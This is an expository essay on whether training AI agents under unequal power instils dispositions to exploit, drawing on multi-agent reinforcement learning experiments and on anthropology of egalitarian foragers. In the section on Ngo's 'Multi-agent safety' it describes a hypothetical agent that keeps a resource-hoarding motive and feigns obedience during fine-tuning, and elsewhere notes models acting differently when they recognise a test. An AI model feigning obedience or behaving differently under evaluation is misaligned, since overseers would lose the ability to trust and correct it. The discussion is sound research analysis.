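# How the power structure of a training environment shapes the social norms agents learn

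## The question and the concepts it needs

Artificial agents often learn in a shared environment, where what each agent gets depends partly on what the others do. The people who build such an environment decide, deliberately or not, how much each agent can do to the others. This distribution of abilities is the environment's power structure. Anthropologists have long connected the balance of power in foraging bands with the rules those bands live by, and primatologists have done the same for monkeys and apes. The question for artificial agents is whether they become disposed to exploit weaker partners when they learn among unequals, and to share when they learn among equals.

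If two agents gather apples in one orchard and only one carries a beam that knocks the other out of play, the armed agent can take whatever is left when apples run short. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran a larger version of this case, with twelve agents and one working beam, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples regrew faster where more apples were nearby, and never regrew in a patch picked bare. A hit removed its target for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode and earned the shooter no direct reward. The armed agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested it without exhausting it, and collected more apples than they did. The unarmed agents generally stripped the rest of the map.

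That result describes an agent that still holds its advantage. It leaves open what the same agent would do on another map, with other partners, or after losing the beam. The stronger claim, that training under unequal power reliably produces agents disposed to exploit, needs three links to hold:

1. Unequal power makes exploitation pay.
2. Training reinforces what pays.
3. What training reinforces persists in other settings.

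The links can fail separately. An agent may never discover a way to gain by exploiting its partners, or it may discover one and stop using it as soon as the advantage disappears.

### Kinds of power

Power, in what follows, is an agent's ability to change what another agent gets. A power asymmetry is a lasting difference in that ability between agents who interact. An environment can create one in many ways:

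- Permitted actions: one agent can remove others from the orchard and they cannot remove it.
- Strength: both agents can fight, but one wins four fights out of five.
- Information: a supplier sees the most that a purchaser can pay, as in a bargaining experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).
- Order of moves: one agent proposes a split, and the other can only accept or reject it.
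- Outside options: one trader has other buyers waiting and the other has none, so a failed deal hurts only one of them.
- Punishment: one agent can fine a partner who cheats, and the partner cannot fine back.
- Exit: one agent can drop its partner and find another.
- Learning: one agent holds its behaviour fixed while the other adapts to it.

These can offset one another. For example, an armed agent has little to gain from its weapon if its partners can leave freely. For AI agents already working for people and firms, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences by availability (who has an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents an owner can run).

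### How agents learn together

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment, where each learns from its own rewards and affects the others' rewards. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, make the common simplification that each agent is a naive learner, meaning that it treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn. To a naive learner, the environment seems to change over time because the other agents' policies keep changing.

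In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, which guarantees an opponent of about the right skill. The two sides can still differ in power, for example when only one is armed. A single policy that plays the armed side in one episode and the unarmed side in the next experiences any exploitation from both sides, unlike an agent that only ever plays the armed side.

When learning settles, the agents' policies are often near a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be fair or good for the group.

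The statement that training reinforces rewarded behaviour is also ambiguous, because developers copy and discard whole agents as well as adjusting them. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a population of copies that all face the same choice between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations, only the copies that chose the task reproduce; in the other 20 per cent, only those that chose conduct do. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a population of only such copies dies out in the first generation that selects for conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run when 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct, although a copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The result depends on all copies facing the same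 selection rule in each generation and on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants. Still, it shows how selection across a mixture of environments can eliminate a habit that succeeds in most episodes.

### Two games and what power does to them

Game theorists summarise an encounter in a table of payoffs. Leibo and colleagues give these numbers for two standard games, with A's payoff first in each cell.

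Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken:

| | B yields | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A presses | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. In Chicken, the worst outcome occurs when both agents press, so each does best to yield if the other presses and to press if the other yields. This gives two stable equilibria, one where A gets 4 and B gets 1, and one where B gets 4 and A gets 1. The payoffs in the table don't determine which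 one the agents reach.

A small change in power can change the outcome of both games. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma B can fine A 2 points whenever A defects, without losing any points itself. A now does better by cooperating whatever B does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1). B then does best by defecting, so the payoffs go from 1 each to 0 for A and 4 for B. If both agents can impose the same fine, both cooperate and get 3 each. The punishment therefore produces the least fair outcome in the table when only one agent can use it and the fairest when both can. In Chicken, taking the pressing action away from B leaves only the equilibrium that favours A.

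The payoff link holds in theory, and there is some evidence for it in working systems. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early studies in which less capable AI agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones. But an advantage does not always benefit the agent that has it. In the supplier and purchaser experiment, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* found exploitation when the information gap was large, while a moderate gap could make the market fail. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in the Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why bargaining under uncertainty breaks down: a bigger demand earns more if the other side accepts it, but is more likely to be refused. An agent that knows only a little more than its partner may therefore demand too much and get nothing.

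The exact payoffs also matter. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) uses a harsher version of Chicken. An agent that presses against a yielding partner gets 5, and the partner gets −2. Each gets 0 if both yield and −10 if both press. The pair earns 3 in total when one presses and the other yields, but nothing when both yield, so a group playing this game gains from having somebody press. It would do better to take turns, which would give each agent an average of 1.5 instead of 5 for one and −2 for the other.

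### Definitions that an experiment can measure

A norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that agents expect of one another and are worse off for breaking. An experimenter can measure how regularly pairs follow the pattern, check whether agents act on it as soon as they recognise a partner, and force one agent to deviate to see what it loses. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, define norms more narrowly, as collective patterns of sanctioning. The broader definition suits Chicken, where an agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if it stops yielding to a presser, even if no agent intends to punish it.

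Under an egalitarian norm no agent can regularly take more than others by threat or force. Under a despotic norm high-ranking agents regularly take more and low-ranking agents yield. Rachum and colleagues offer a measure of who yields. An agent's aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which it presses, and one agent dominates another when their aggressiveness towards each other differs by more than a threshold, which they set at 0.55. For who takes more, Perolat and colleagues use an equality score built on the Gini coefficient:

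E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is what agent i collects in an episode. Payoffs of 3 and 3 score 1, and payoffs of 4 and 1 score 0.7. With two agents the score cannot fall below 0.5, even if one takes everything, so scores from groups of different sizes do not compare directly. Perolat and colleagues also measure peace, as the average number of agents in play and not serving a time-out. Peace is a poor guide to equality. Once low-ranking agents have learned to stay away, a despotic norm can be very peaceful.

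Exploitation is narrower than inequality. An agent exploits a partner when it gains from the partner's inability to effectively refuse or punish, and leaves the partner worse off than under an available fairer arrangement. Measuring exploitation requires comparing the partner's outcome with the fairer arrangement and checking whether the taking stops when the partner gains a way to refuse. In the first Chicken table, an agent that always yields gets 1, but would get 3 if both agents showed restraint. The apple experiment is less clear because, although the armed agent collected more than the others, groups in which nobody could use the beam also ran down their apples. The unarmed agents might therefore have done little better if nobody had been armed.

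Comparing raw payoffs can even give the wrong answer about which agent did better. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the betrayed partner three, so the betrayed partner appears to have won. Demir and colleagues propose placing each agent's payoff within its own range, from its worst outcome to its best, before comparing agents. Their example also shows that payoffs can be unequal without unequal power, since the conviction gives neither prisoner any control over the other.

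A disposition is a tendency that persists when the setting, the partner or the balance of power changes. Role-conditioned behaviour, by contrast, is what an agent does because of the position it is given, without any training in that position. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) has language models share a common pool in which a dominant agent can take what remains. In the most unequal version, GPT-4o-mini took 95.5 per cent of the remainder and o3 took 20.5 per cent. Models clearly bring different tendencies to a powerful role, but these results cannot show that training under unequal power caused them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it tends to do, and notes that an agent may follow a norm only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. Such an agent can look fair for as long as its partners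 are able to retaliate.

### Where the concern comes from

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described the worry about persistence in *Multi-agent safety* in 2020. He supposed that developers might reach general intelligence by letting agents compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, rewarding them for something unimportant in itself, such as gathering virtual food. The agents would learn much of their behavior from dealing with one another, and only indirectly from the reward. After a long phase of this training, developers would briefly fine-tune the agents on real work, much as humans get a few years of schooling after a long evolutionary history.

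Suppose the agent has acquired a motive to amass resources, because doing so reliably helped it in the simulation, and developers then fine-tune it to run a company without hoarding. The agent could lose the motive, or it could keep it and infer that feigning obedience will bring it more resources later. In either case it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thought the agent was more likely to keep the motive, because feigning obedience requires only one additional inference, while losing the motive requires removing a goal that training had reinforced for a very long time. He proposed training agents to be obedient during the long phase. This proposal belongs to the series *Shaping safer goals*, whose techniques he described as speculative brainstorming.

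The argument applies best to motives that help in nearly every situation in the training environment. Ngo's candidates were gathering resources and building coalitions. Exploiting the weak is not obviously such a motive, because it helps an agent only while that agent is the stronger one, and an agent that is sometimes weak has just as much reason to learn when to yield. An agent that always had power over its partners would lack that reason, because taking from them would benefit it almost every time.

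Later writers mostly emphasize competition. Hammond and colleagues suggest that competitive training could select for aggression, deception and spite, as evolution plausibly did in humans, particularly when developers reward agents for their performance relative to others. They leave open whether agents rewarded this way become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. Relative reward and unequal power are different variables, since two agents' rewards can be wholly opposed or largely aligned whether the agents are equally strong or very unequal.

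El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on whichever of two competing messages a simulated audience preferred in sales, elections and social media. Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons with the original models, but some of the increases were small. For example, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 per cent to at most 2.60. The competitors had equal power, and the tests used new products, candidates and news stories within the same tasks. The experiment is good evidence that training strengthens whatever behaviour wins, but it provides little evidence about unequal power or transfer to other settings.

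Competition may also have the opposite effect. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argued in December 2025 that competition produced human kindness and fairness, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight. The first condition he lists is roughly equal power, which lets a coalition overrule a would-be dictator. Anthropologists call this check reverse dominance when they find it in foraging bands. Millidge adds that coalitions can still work when one individual is more powerful than any other, because overpowering everyone together takes far more power. If he is right, the distribution of power determines whether competition encourages kindness and fairness.

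Brennan and colleagues model how long a learned tendency lasts. In their model, the more experience an agent has of an environment that rewards good conduct, the more later training on the task alone is needed to reverse what it learned. The tendency is easier to reverse in an agent with finite memory, and violations can appear well before the overall tendency reverses. Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment can instil bad conduct just as effectively. Their agents do not differ in power, so the model only addresses how long a tendency lasts.

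### The test that would settle it

An experiment that could separate a disposition from role-conditioned behaviour has three parts:

1. Vary only the power structure. In one condition both agents can use the beam, and in the other only one can. The map, the reward rule, the learning algorithm and the length of training stay the same.
2. Train many groups of agents under each condition, assigning the advantage at random.
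3. Switch learning off and test the trained agents with partners they have never met, first with power equalised and then with power reversed.

The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If training left a disposition to exploit | If behaviour follows the role |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly strong agent, equal power | Takes more than agents trained among equals | Takes about as much as they do |
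| Formerly strong agent, now weak | Keeps pressing, even at a loss | Yields |
| Formerly weak agent, now strong | Takes less than an agent trained as the strong one | Takes about as much |

In the last row, an agent whose beam never worked has never learned to aim, so its apparent restraint after the reversal may only be a lack of skill. Every agent therefore needs some practice with the beam beforehand, in a setting where using it takes nothing from anyone.

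The choice of partners matters too, because an agent has more reason to take from a partner that always yields than from one that always resists. A test with only one type of partner could therefore make the same agent look greedy or fair. Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating agents against diverse populations of partners for the related reason that an agent that does well among similar agents may fail among hostile ones. Tests also need varied settings. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest that scored language-model agents on mutual gains in scenarios ranging from negotiation to collective action. The agents fell well short of the generalisation that reliable cooperation requires, especially in scenarios that called for persuasion or norm enforcement.

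Language models pose problems for experiments that apple-gathering networks do not. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that their choices change with the wording of a game, that their training data probably includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A language model that cooperates in a textbook game after its power grows may only be repeating what its training data says about that game.

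## How foraging bands restrain would-be dominants, and when they fail

Anthropologists study how power shapes norms by comparing existing societies, since they cannot randomly assign societies to equal or unequal power. They usually start with mobile foragers. In many foraging bands, no one can give orders and hunters share large game with the whole camp, even though some members are stronger or more skilful than others. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this egalitarianism an apparent anomaly, because African apes, human chiefdoms and states all have marked dominance hierarchies. He proposed that the weaker members of a band act together to restrain the stronger ones.

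### Reverse dominance

Boehm assumes that people tend to seek status and would dominate one another if they could. In an ordinary dominance hierarchy, a few strong individuals control the others one at a time, but in what he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, the others form a coalition and control anyone who tries to rise above them. On this account, people have to keep enforcing equality. Boehm developed the idea in his 1999 book *Hierarchy in the Forest*. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011), an essay on the book, quotes his claim that an egalitarian political style is highly predictable wherever people live in small groups that run their own affairs.

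When somebody boasts, gives orders or refuses to share, the others tease him, and stop as soon as he does. If he carries on, they shun him, as *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) describes. People can also ignore or disobey a leader who oversteps, or follow somebody else. After that, the band may move away from him or expel him. Killing is the last resort. According to *Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024), egalitarian groups reserve it for upstarts who might challenge the norms themselves.

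The order makes sense because each step tends to harm the group more than the one before. A joke does almost no harm, an expulsion loses the group a hunter, and a killing can start a feud. The severe sanctions also make the mild ones more effective, because a man has more reason to heed a joke if he knows that the people laughing can desert him or drive him out.

Boehm's 1993 article draws on a cross-cultural survey of the methods ordinary members use to control their leaders. Such a survey can show that people in different societies use these sanctions deliberately, but not how often the sanctions work, because an ethnographer is more likely to record a memorable humiliation than the times a bully got his way and nobody objected.

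Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, made a more systematic count for four African groups: the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, the San of southern Africa, the Hadza of Tanzania, and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. They coded whether each of 666 paragraphs from 73 ethnographic documents mentioned or denied six practices that help keep people equal: moving camp, open access to resources, sharing, leadership without coercion, decisions by consensus, and the enforcement of norms. 543 paragraphs touched on at least one practice. Of these, norm enforcement came up in 72 per cent of the paragraphs on the Mbuti, 48 per cent on the Hadza, 45 per cent on the San and 30 per cent on the Okiek.

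Those percentages reflect what ethnographers chose to write about, and the Hadza and Okiek figures rest on only 33 and 43 paragraphs. The groups' different methods of restraint are more informative. The Mbuti and San rely mostly on collective ridicule and disapproval, while the Hadza make few joint decisions and rely more on each person's ability to leave or fight back.

### Day-to-day enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi

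The best-known example of levelling comes from Richard Lee, who worked among the !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari whom later writers mostly call the Ju/'hoansi. When a hunter kills a large animal, the others belittle the meat. One man told Lee that a successful young hunter starts to think of himself as a chief, and that by calling his kill worthless, "we cool his heart and make him gentle". *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* reprints the remark. Lee also reported, as Thomson and colleagues note, that a hunter who has had repeated success may stop hunting for a while so that others get the attention, and that the !Kung use their word for "chief" mockingly.

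Anecdotes like these don't show how often people level one another, or what harm results. For *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) went through her field notes on 308 conversations, about half from 1974 and half from 1996–97. People criticised somebody in 171 of them and praised somebody in only 22. Of the 171 cases of criticism, 22 per cent were joking, mocking or pantomime, 41 per cent were plain complaints, 35 per cent were harsh criticism, and 2 per cent involved violence.

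The Ju/'hoansi treated dominance differently from other offences. Wiessner counted 235 issues that drew punishment, of which 29 were what she calls big-shot behaviour. Three or more people joined in the criticism in all 29. When somebody neglected an obligation to kin, a coalition formed in only 12 of 43 cases, and the injured relative usually complained alone. People also rarely criticised idlers. Only 5 of the 32 complaints about stinginess, greed or laziness concerned low work effort, although every camp had capable people who produced far less than others.

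Anyone could punish others or be punished. Wiessner asked people whom they considered "strong", meaning persuasive, productive and well connected, and they named about a quarter of the adults. Strong people both started and received criticism about twice as often as average people. For example, a respected leader at the settlement of /Kae/kae, one of the few cattle owners there, came under attack in 1974 for acting the big shot and failing to share meat. He listened in silence. Some time later he said that one of his cows had become dangerous to people, killed it and gave meat to many of his neighbours.

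Wiessner found that 18 of 124 cases of group punishment were followed by visible reform or a stated intention to reform. In 11 cases the punishers suffered some harm, from tense relations to the loss of a camp member. Complaints by one person got no visible response 63 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for complaints by a group. Complaining as a group probably helped, but individuals and groups mostly complained about different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. The conversations Wiessner studied also weren't a random sample, and a single offence could produce several of them.

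In Wiessner's explanation, punishing someone carries little risk because anybody can do it and nobody is powerful enough to retaliate, and nobody becomes that powerful because punishing carries little risk. If she is right, equality among the Ju/'hoansi maintains itself, but a person who acquired the means to retaliate could break the cycle. The conversations can't show how the cycle began.

### Weapons, coalitions and the freedom to leave

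Differences in strength matter most when two people fight bare-handed and neither can get away. Foragers' circumstances change each part of that.

Weapons narrow the gap between fighters, because a man who wins four fistfights out of five can still be killed by a neighbour who waits for him with a poisoned arrow. Thomson and colleagues quote the anthropologist James Woodburn as writing that Hadza men hold a monopoly on the bow and poisoned arrow, the most obvious means of coercion. Bloodshed is rare, but the possibility of it makes people wary of openly breaking the norms. Hadza men are roughly equal to one another, but initiated men reserve certain prized cuts of meat for themselves. This is what one would expect if only people able to do harm were treated as equals, although it doesn't prove that the men's monopoly on weapons produced the rule about meat.

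Coalitions work even without weapons, since two or three people can usually overpower one. But somebody has to go first, and the person who starts a fight with a bully bears more of the risk. Talking reduces this problem, because people can find out who shares a grievance before anyone confronts the offender. In a tenth of Wiessner's cases the offender was absent, and those present were building a coalition for later. A coalition also doesn't need everybody to join. Everyone present took part in only 43 of 128 cases of group punishment, and Wiessner thinks some held back on purpose, so that the offender would still have friends and would stay in camp.

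The freedom to leave limits what anyone can take. Suppose a person gets 10 units of food by staying in camp, and could get 9 in another camp but would use up 1 in moving there. Leaving would give him 8, so a bully who takes more than 2 will drive him away. If moving used up 6, leaving would give him only 3, and the bully could take up to 7 before he left. Mobile foragers usually lose little by moving. Woodburn wrote that for the Hadza moving "involves no loss of property and no sacrifice of any important interests". They have relatives in other camps, and own little that they can't carry.

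### Why a selfish bystander might help the victim

Boehm's account leaves open how coalitions against bullies got started. The victim has an obvious reason to resist, but a bystander who helps takes a risk to protect somebody else's food. Gavrilets's *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012) presents a model in which helping can evolve among selfish, unrelated individuals who don't track reputations or return favours.

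The model begins with a group of individuals of different strength and no helpers. During its life each one finds 50 items of food, worth 1 unit each. Every time, another member of the group challenges the finder for the item, and each of the two either fights or gives way:

- If the challenger does not fight, the finder keeps the item.
- If only the challenger fights, the challenger takes it.
- If both fight, the stronger is more likely to win, and both pay a cost, which is much larger for the loser.

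This is a version of Chicken in which one player already has the food. Each individual inherits two thresholds for how much stronger than its opponent it must seem before it fights, one for when it is the finder and one for when it is the challenger. Natural selection adjusts these thresholds. When fighting greatly reduces fitness, individuals evolve to fight only if they are clearly stronger. The weak give up their food without a struggle, so fights are rare and inequality is high.

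Gavrilets then lets a third individual watch each challenge and side with the finder. A third inherited threshold governs when it does so. The helper never gets any of the food and may pay the cost of a fight, so its immediate payoff is zero at best. It can still gain, because what matters for evolution is its share of the next generation. An individual i that ends up with resources Rᵢ has a share of

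wᵢ = Rᵢ^β / Σⱼ Rⱼ^β

where β measures how strongly reproduction favours the richest. If β is above 1, every unit that moves from a poor individual to a rich one raises the total in the denominator, and everyone else's share shrinks.

Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?* describes Gavrilets's example of three individuals who each have 1 unit and so a third of the offspring. If A robs B, the holdings become 2, 0 and 1. With β = 2, these count as 4, 0 and 1, so A has 80 per cent of the offspring, and C's share falls from 33 to 20 per cent even though C still has 1 unit. C would therefore do better to stop the robbery if success is certain and the effort uses up less than about 29 per cent of what C owns. With β = 1, C would still have a third of the offspring after the robbery and so no reason to interfere.

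The same arithmetic explains why group size matters. In a group of ten where everyone starts with 1 unit, one robbery cuts a bystander's share from 10 per cent to 8.3, and stopping it is worthwhile only if the bystander gives up less than about 10 per cent of their holdings to do so. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* reaches a similar conclusion using another model of the same family of games.

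Whether C can stop A depends on how well two weak individuals fight together. Gavrilets sets the strength of a pair at their average strength times 2^α, so their strengths simply add up when α = 1, while at α = 3 they fight as well as eight such individuals would under simple addition. In his simulations of 200 groups, helping evolved only when α was about 3 or more and individuals could judge one another's strength fairly accurately. It evolved more readily in small groups and where the existing hierarchy was steep. Where helping evolved, bullying fell dramatically but never disappeared.

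In the model, power clearly causes a pattern of behaviour. Changing α changes only what coalitions can do, and bystanders evolve to intervene or not as a result. Behaviour also depends on an individual's position, because each one carries thresholds for bullying, resisting and helping, and uses whichever applies. Gavrilets sums up the evolved psychology as "help if helping is feasible". An individual from an egalitarian group would therefore still take food from a weaker one if nobody were there to stop it.

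The requirement that two should fight like eight is demanding, and evidence from living people casts some doubt on whether bystanders in small societies readily make sacrifices to intervene. Marlowe, in *More altruistic punishment in larger societies* (2008), found that people in larger societies were more willing to give up some of their own money to punish a stranger for treating a third person unfairly. But foragers may seldom need to sacrifice much. Wiessner's punishers mostly talked, and they rarely suffered for it. Talk is also central to the model in Calmettes and Weiss's *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017). Its individuals want to dominate and resent being dominated. As their capacity for gossip grows, they can pool that resentment, until the hierarchy suddenly gives way to a coalition of the whole population, which is large enough that two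 members don't need to fight like eight.

### Storage, inheritance and wealth that lasts

Woodburn distinguished immediate-return foragers, who eat what they get within a short time, from delayed-return foragers, who put work into things they benefit from later, such as beehives, fish weirs or stored food. People who own hives or stores have something to defend and can't easily leave, and others come to depend on them. The Okiek fit this description better than the Hadza, Mbuti or San. Their patrilineal lineages own the rights to forest products, above all honey, and sons inherit the hives. Fewer than 5 per cent of the Okiek paragraphs in Thomson and colleagues' sample mention moving away, compared with 24 per cent for the Mbuti and 48 per cent for the Hadza. Okiek elders still cannot command anyone, so the difference is one of degree. The comparison also rests on a single delayed-return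 group, which differs from the other three in many ways besides its hives.

A larger comparison shows what happens to wealth that parents can hand on. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, gathered data on parents and children in 21 populations. They distinguished embodied wealth (such as strength, skill and number of children), relational wealth (exchange partners and allies) and material wealth (such as land, livestock and boats). For each kind they estimated a coefficient b, which measures how closely children's wealth follows that of their parents. Their model says that a household's wealth, measured in logarithms, is

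wᵢ = b·wₚ + (1 − b)·w̄ + λᵢ

where wₚ is the parents' wealth, w̄ is the population average and λᵢ is luck, such as a good hunt or a cattle disease. If luck has variance σ² in each generation, inequality eventually settles at a variance of

σ² / (1 − b²)

With b = 0.2, inheritance adds only 4 per cent to the inequality that luck creates in each generation. With b = 0.6, it adds 56 per cent. With b = 0.9, total inequality is more than five times what luck creates in one generation, because the effects of good and bad luck stay in families for many generations.

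The estimates of b differ much more between kinds of wealth than the simple contrast between foragers and farmers would suggest:

| Economy | Material wealth | Relational wealth | Embodied wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.12 to 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.51 |
| Horticulturalists (no ploughs, land plentiful) | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.39 |
| Pastoralists | 0.54 to 0.96 | no estimate | 0.07 |
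| Plough farmers | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.04 to 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate, and some cells contain only one or two estimates. The estimate of 0.96 for cattle among the Sangu of Tanzania has a standard error of 0.42; the other pastoralist estimates for material wealth lie between 0.54 and 0.62. Even so, the gap in material wealth is large. A Datoga herder whose parents had twice the typical herd can expect to have about one and a half times the typical herd. Among the Ju/'hoansi, someone whose parents had twice the usual number of exchange partners can expect to have about 15 per cent more partners than usual.

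Horticulturalists grow crops but pass on little material wealth, and the data of Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues put them with the foragers in overall inequality. Gurven, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2010) drew the conclusion in the title of a follow-up, *Domestication Alone Does Not Lead to Inequality*. Pastoralists and plough farmers both have property that lasts, is worth defending and can be left to their children. Livestock also breeds, so large herds can grow faster than small ones, as *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* points out.

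Heritable wealth and inequality go together in these data, and the model describes how the first could produce the second. The data are weaker evidence about power, because Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues measured wealth, not the power to coerce. The cattle owner at /Kae/kae shows that a rich man may still have to slaughter a cow when his neighbours complain. Causation also runs partly from norms to wealth, since cattle stay in a family only where custom lets sons inherit them. To compare whole economies, the researchers had to weight the three kinds of wealth by importance, and *The economics of early inequality* notes that the weights came from ethnographers' opinions.

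### When leaving becomes too expensive

Wealth gives a would-be despot power over other people, but they can still leave unless something stops them. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, modelled how people might lose the ability to leave. At first, they accept a leader because he is useful. For example, he can coordinate the building of an irrigation system, which lets them grow more food than they could without him. In the model, groups with leaders grew to about twice the size of leaderless ones. Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014) adds that followers were better off even when the leader kept a large part of the surplus.

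At that stage, followers who would get less in a leaderless band have no reason to return to one. The arrangement becomes despotic when the surplus lets groups with leaders expand until there is no room nearby for a leaderless band, and moving further away is dangerous. A follower must then either stay with the leader or risk the journey, so the leader can raise his share until the journey becomes worth the risk. In the example above, this is the change from a moving cost of 1 to a moving cost of 6.

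The leader's large share becomes exploitation only when followers can't leave or remove him and he takes more than he would under a feasible, fairer form of leadership. Anthropologists have long argued over whether hierarchy begins with coercion or consent (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone 2010). Powers and Lehmann argue that it can begin with consent and become coercive once followers can no longer leave, even if what leaders want doesn't change.

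Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy* reports a geographical example from Powers. Several early states arose in the fertile valleys of Peru, where leaving meant crossing mountains. The Amazon basin stayed more egalitarian even after people there took up farming, probably because they could easily find land elsewhere. The contrast fits the model, but it is a weak test because the two regions also differ in soil, crops and much else. Boehm, commenting on the model for *Science*, said that archaeologists have good descriptions of societies before and after the transition but none of the transition itself. It is also uncertain whether farming came first, since *Pathways to social inequality* cites work suggesting that unequal property rights may have emerged before agriculture.

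### What happens when foragers settle

Comparisons between societies leave open whether power shaped the norms or some other difference shaped both. Cases where one people's circumstances changed come closer to an experiment. When some !Kung groups settled permanently, they began to store food, compete for territory and share within narrower circles. Robert Hitchcock reported centralised leadership and differences in wealth (1982, cited in Thomson and colleagues). The Lanoh of Malaysia, who foraged and traded, resettled in larger communities in the late twentieth century. Competition for leadership then grew, and elders asserted more control over younger people's decisions, which they said was necessary for cohesion and security.

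In 1974 the Ju/'hoansi whom Wiessner recorded were still mainly foragers. By 1996–97 those she recorded lived in permanent villages and got about 70 per cent of their living from government rations, wages, craft sales and pensions. Yet who punished whom, and with what result, was remarkably similar in the two periods, and widespread sharing and egalitarian relations survived. So the norms lasted at least some years after the way of life that supposedly produced them. But although leaving a group had become harder, it was still possible, since people visited and changed residence often.

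Enforcement weakened later. Between 1993 and 2003 homicide rose enormously, and offenders often faced few consequences. Wiessner attributes this to rapid change and alcohol, which made punishing offenders so risky that people were no longer willing to do it. That supports the view that the norms depend on punishment carrying little risk for those who punish, though it doesn't show that settlement alone made punishment risky.

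The Tsimane of Bolivia, who forage and grow crops, are the clearest exception to the idea that equality needs constant movement. They move less than the Hadza and have more opportunity to accumulate goods, yet they still make community decisions by consensus and penalise people who boast or refuse to share. Their material wealth passes weakly from parents to children (Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimated the transmission coefficient, b, at 0.02 for household goods), which may be why moving less has reduced equality less. As they became more involved in markets, disputes became more frequent, a few men came to mediate most of them, and informal political influence grew less equal.

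The Hadza can also be compared with the Datoga, who share their territory, trade with them and sometimes marry them. Differences in climate or ignorance of each other's customs therefore can't explain much of the contrast between the two groups. The Datoga keep cattle, pass them down in families, and have formal councils of older men who delegate the physical work. First-born sons inherit positions of leadership. The contrast suggests that norms don't spread easily between people with different property and different opportunities to leave, but it doesn't show which of those differences matters most. Researchers didn't control who settled in any of these cases, and money, markets, alcohol and government officials often arrived together. The field evidence therefore makes a causal effect of power plausible. Only the models demonstrate one, and they do so under assumptions that their builders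 chose.

### How equal are egalitarian foragers?

In a common version of Boehm's argument, humans lived in egalitarian bands for most of their history and hierarchy returned with farming. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki disputed this in 2022. Recent foragers often live on marginal land and deal constantly with farmers and herders, so they may be poor guides to how people lived in the late Pleistocene, before farming began. Singh and Glowacki argue that many earlier foragers were relatively settled, had social classes and cooperated on a large scale. Archaeologists and ethnographers have documented such foragers who stored food and had pronounced ranks.

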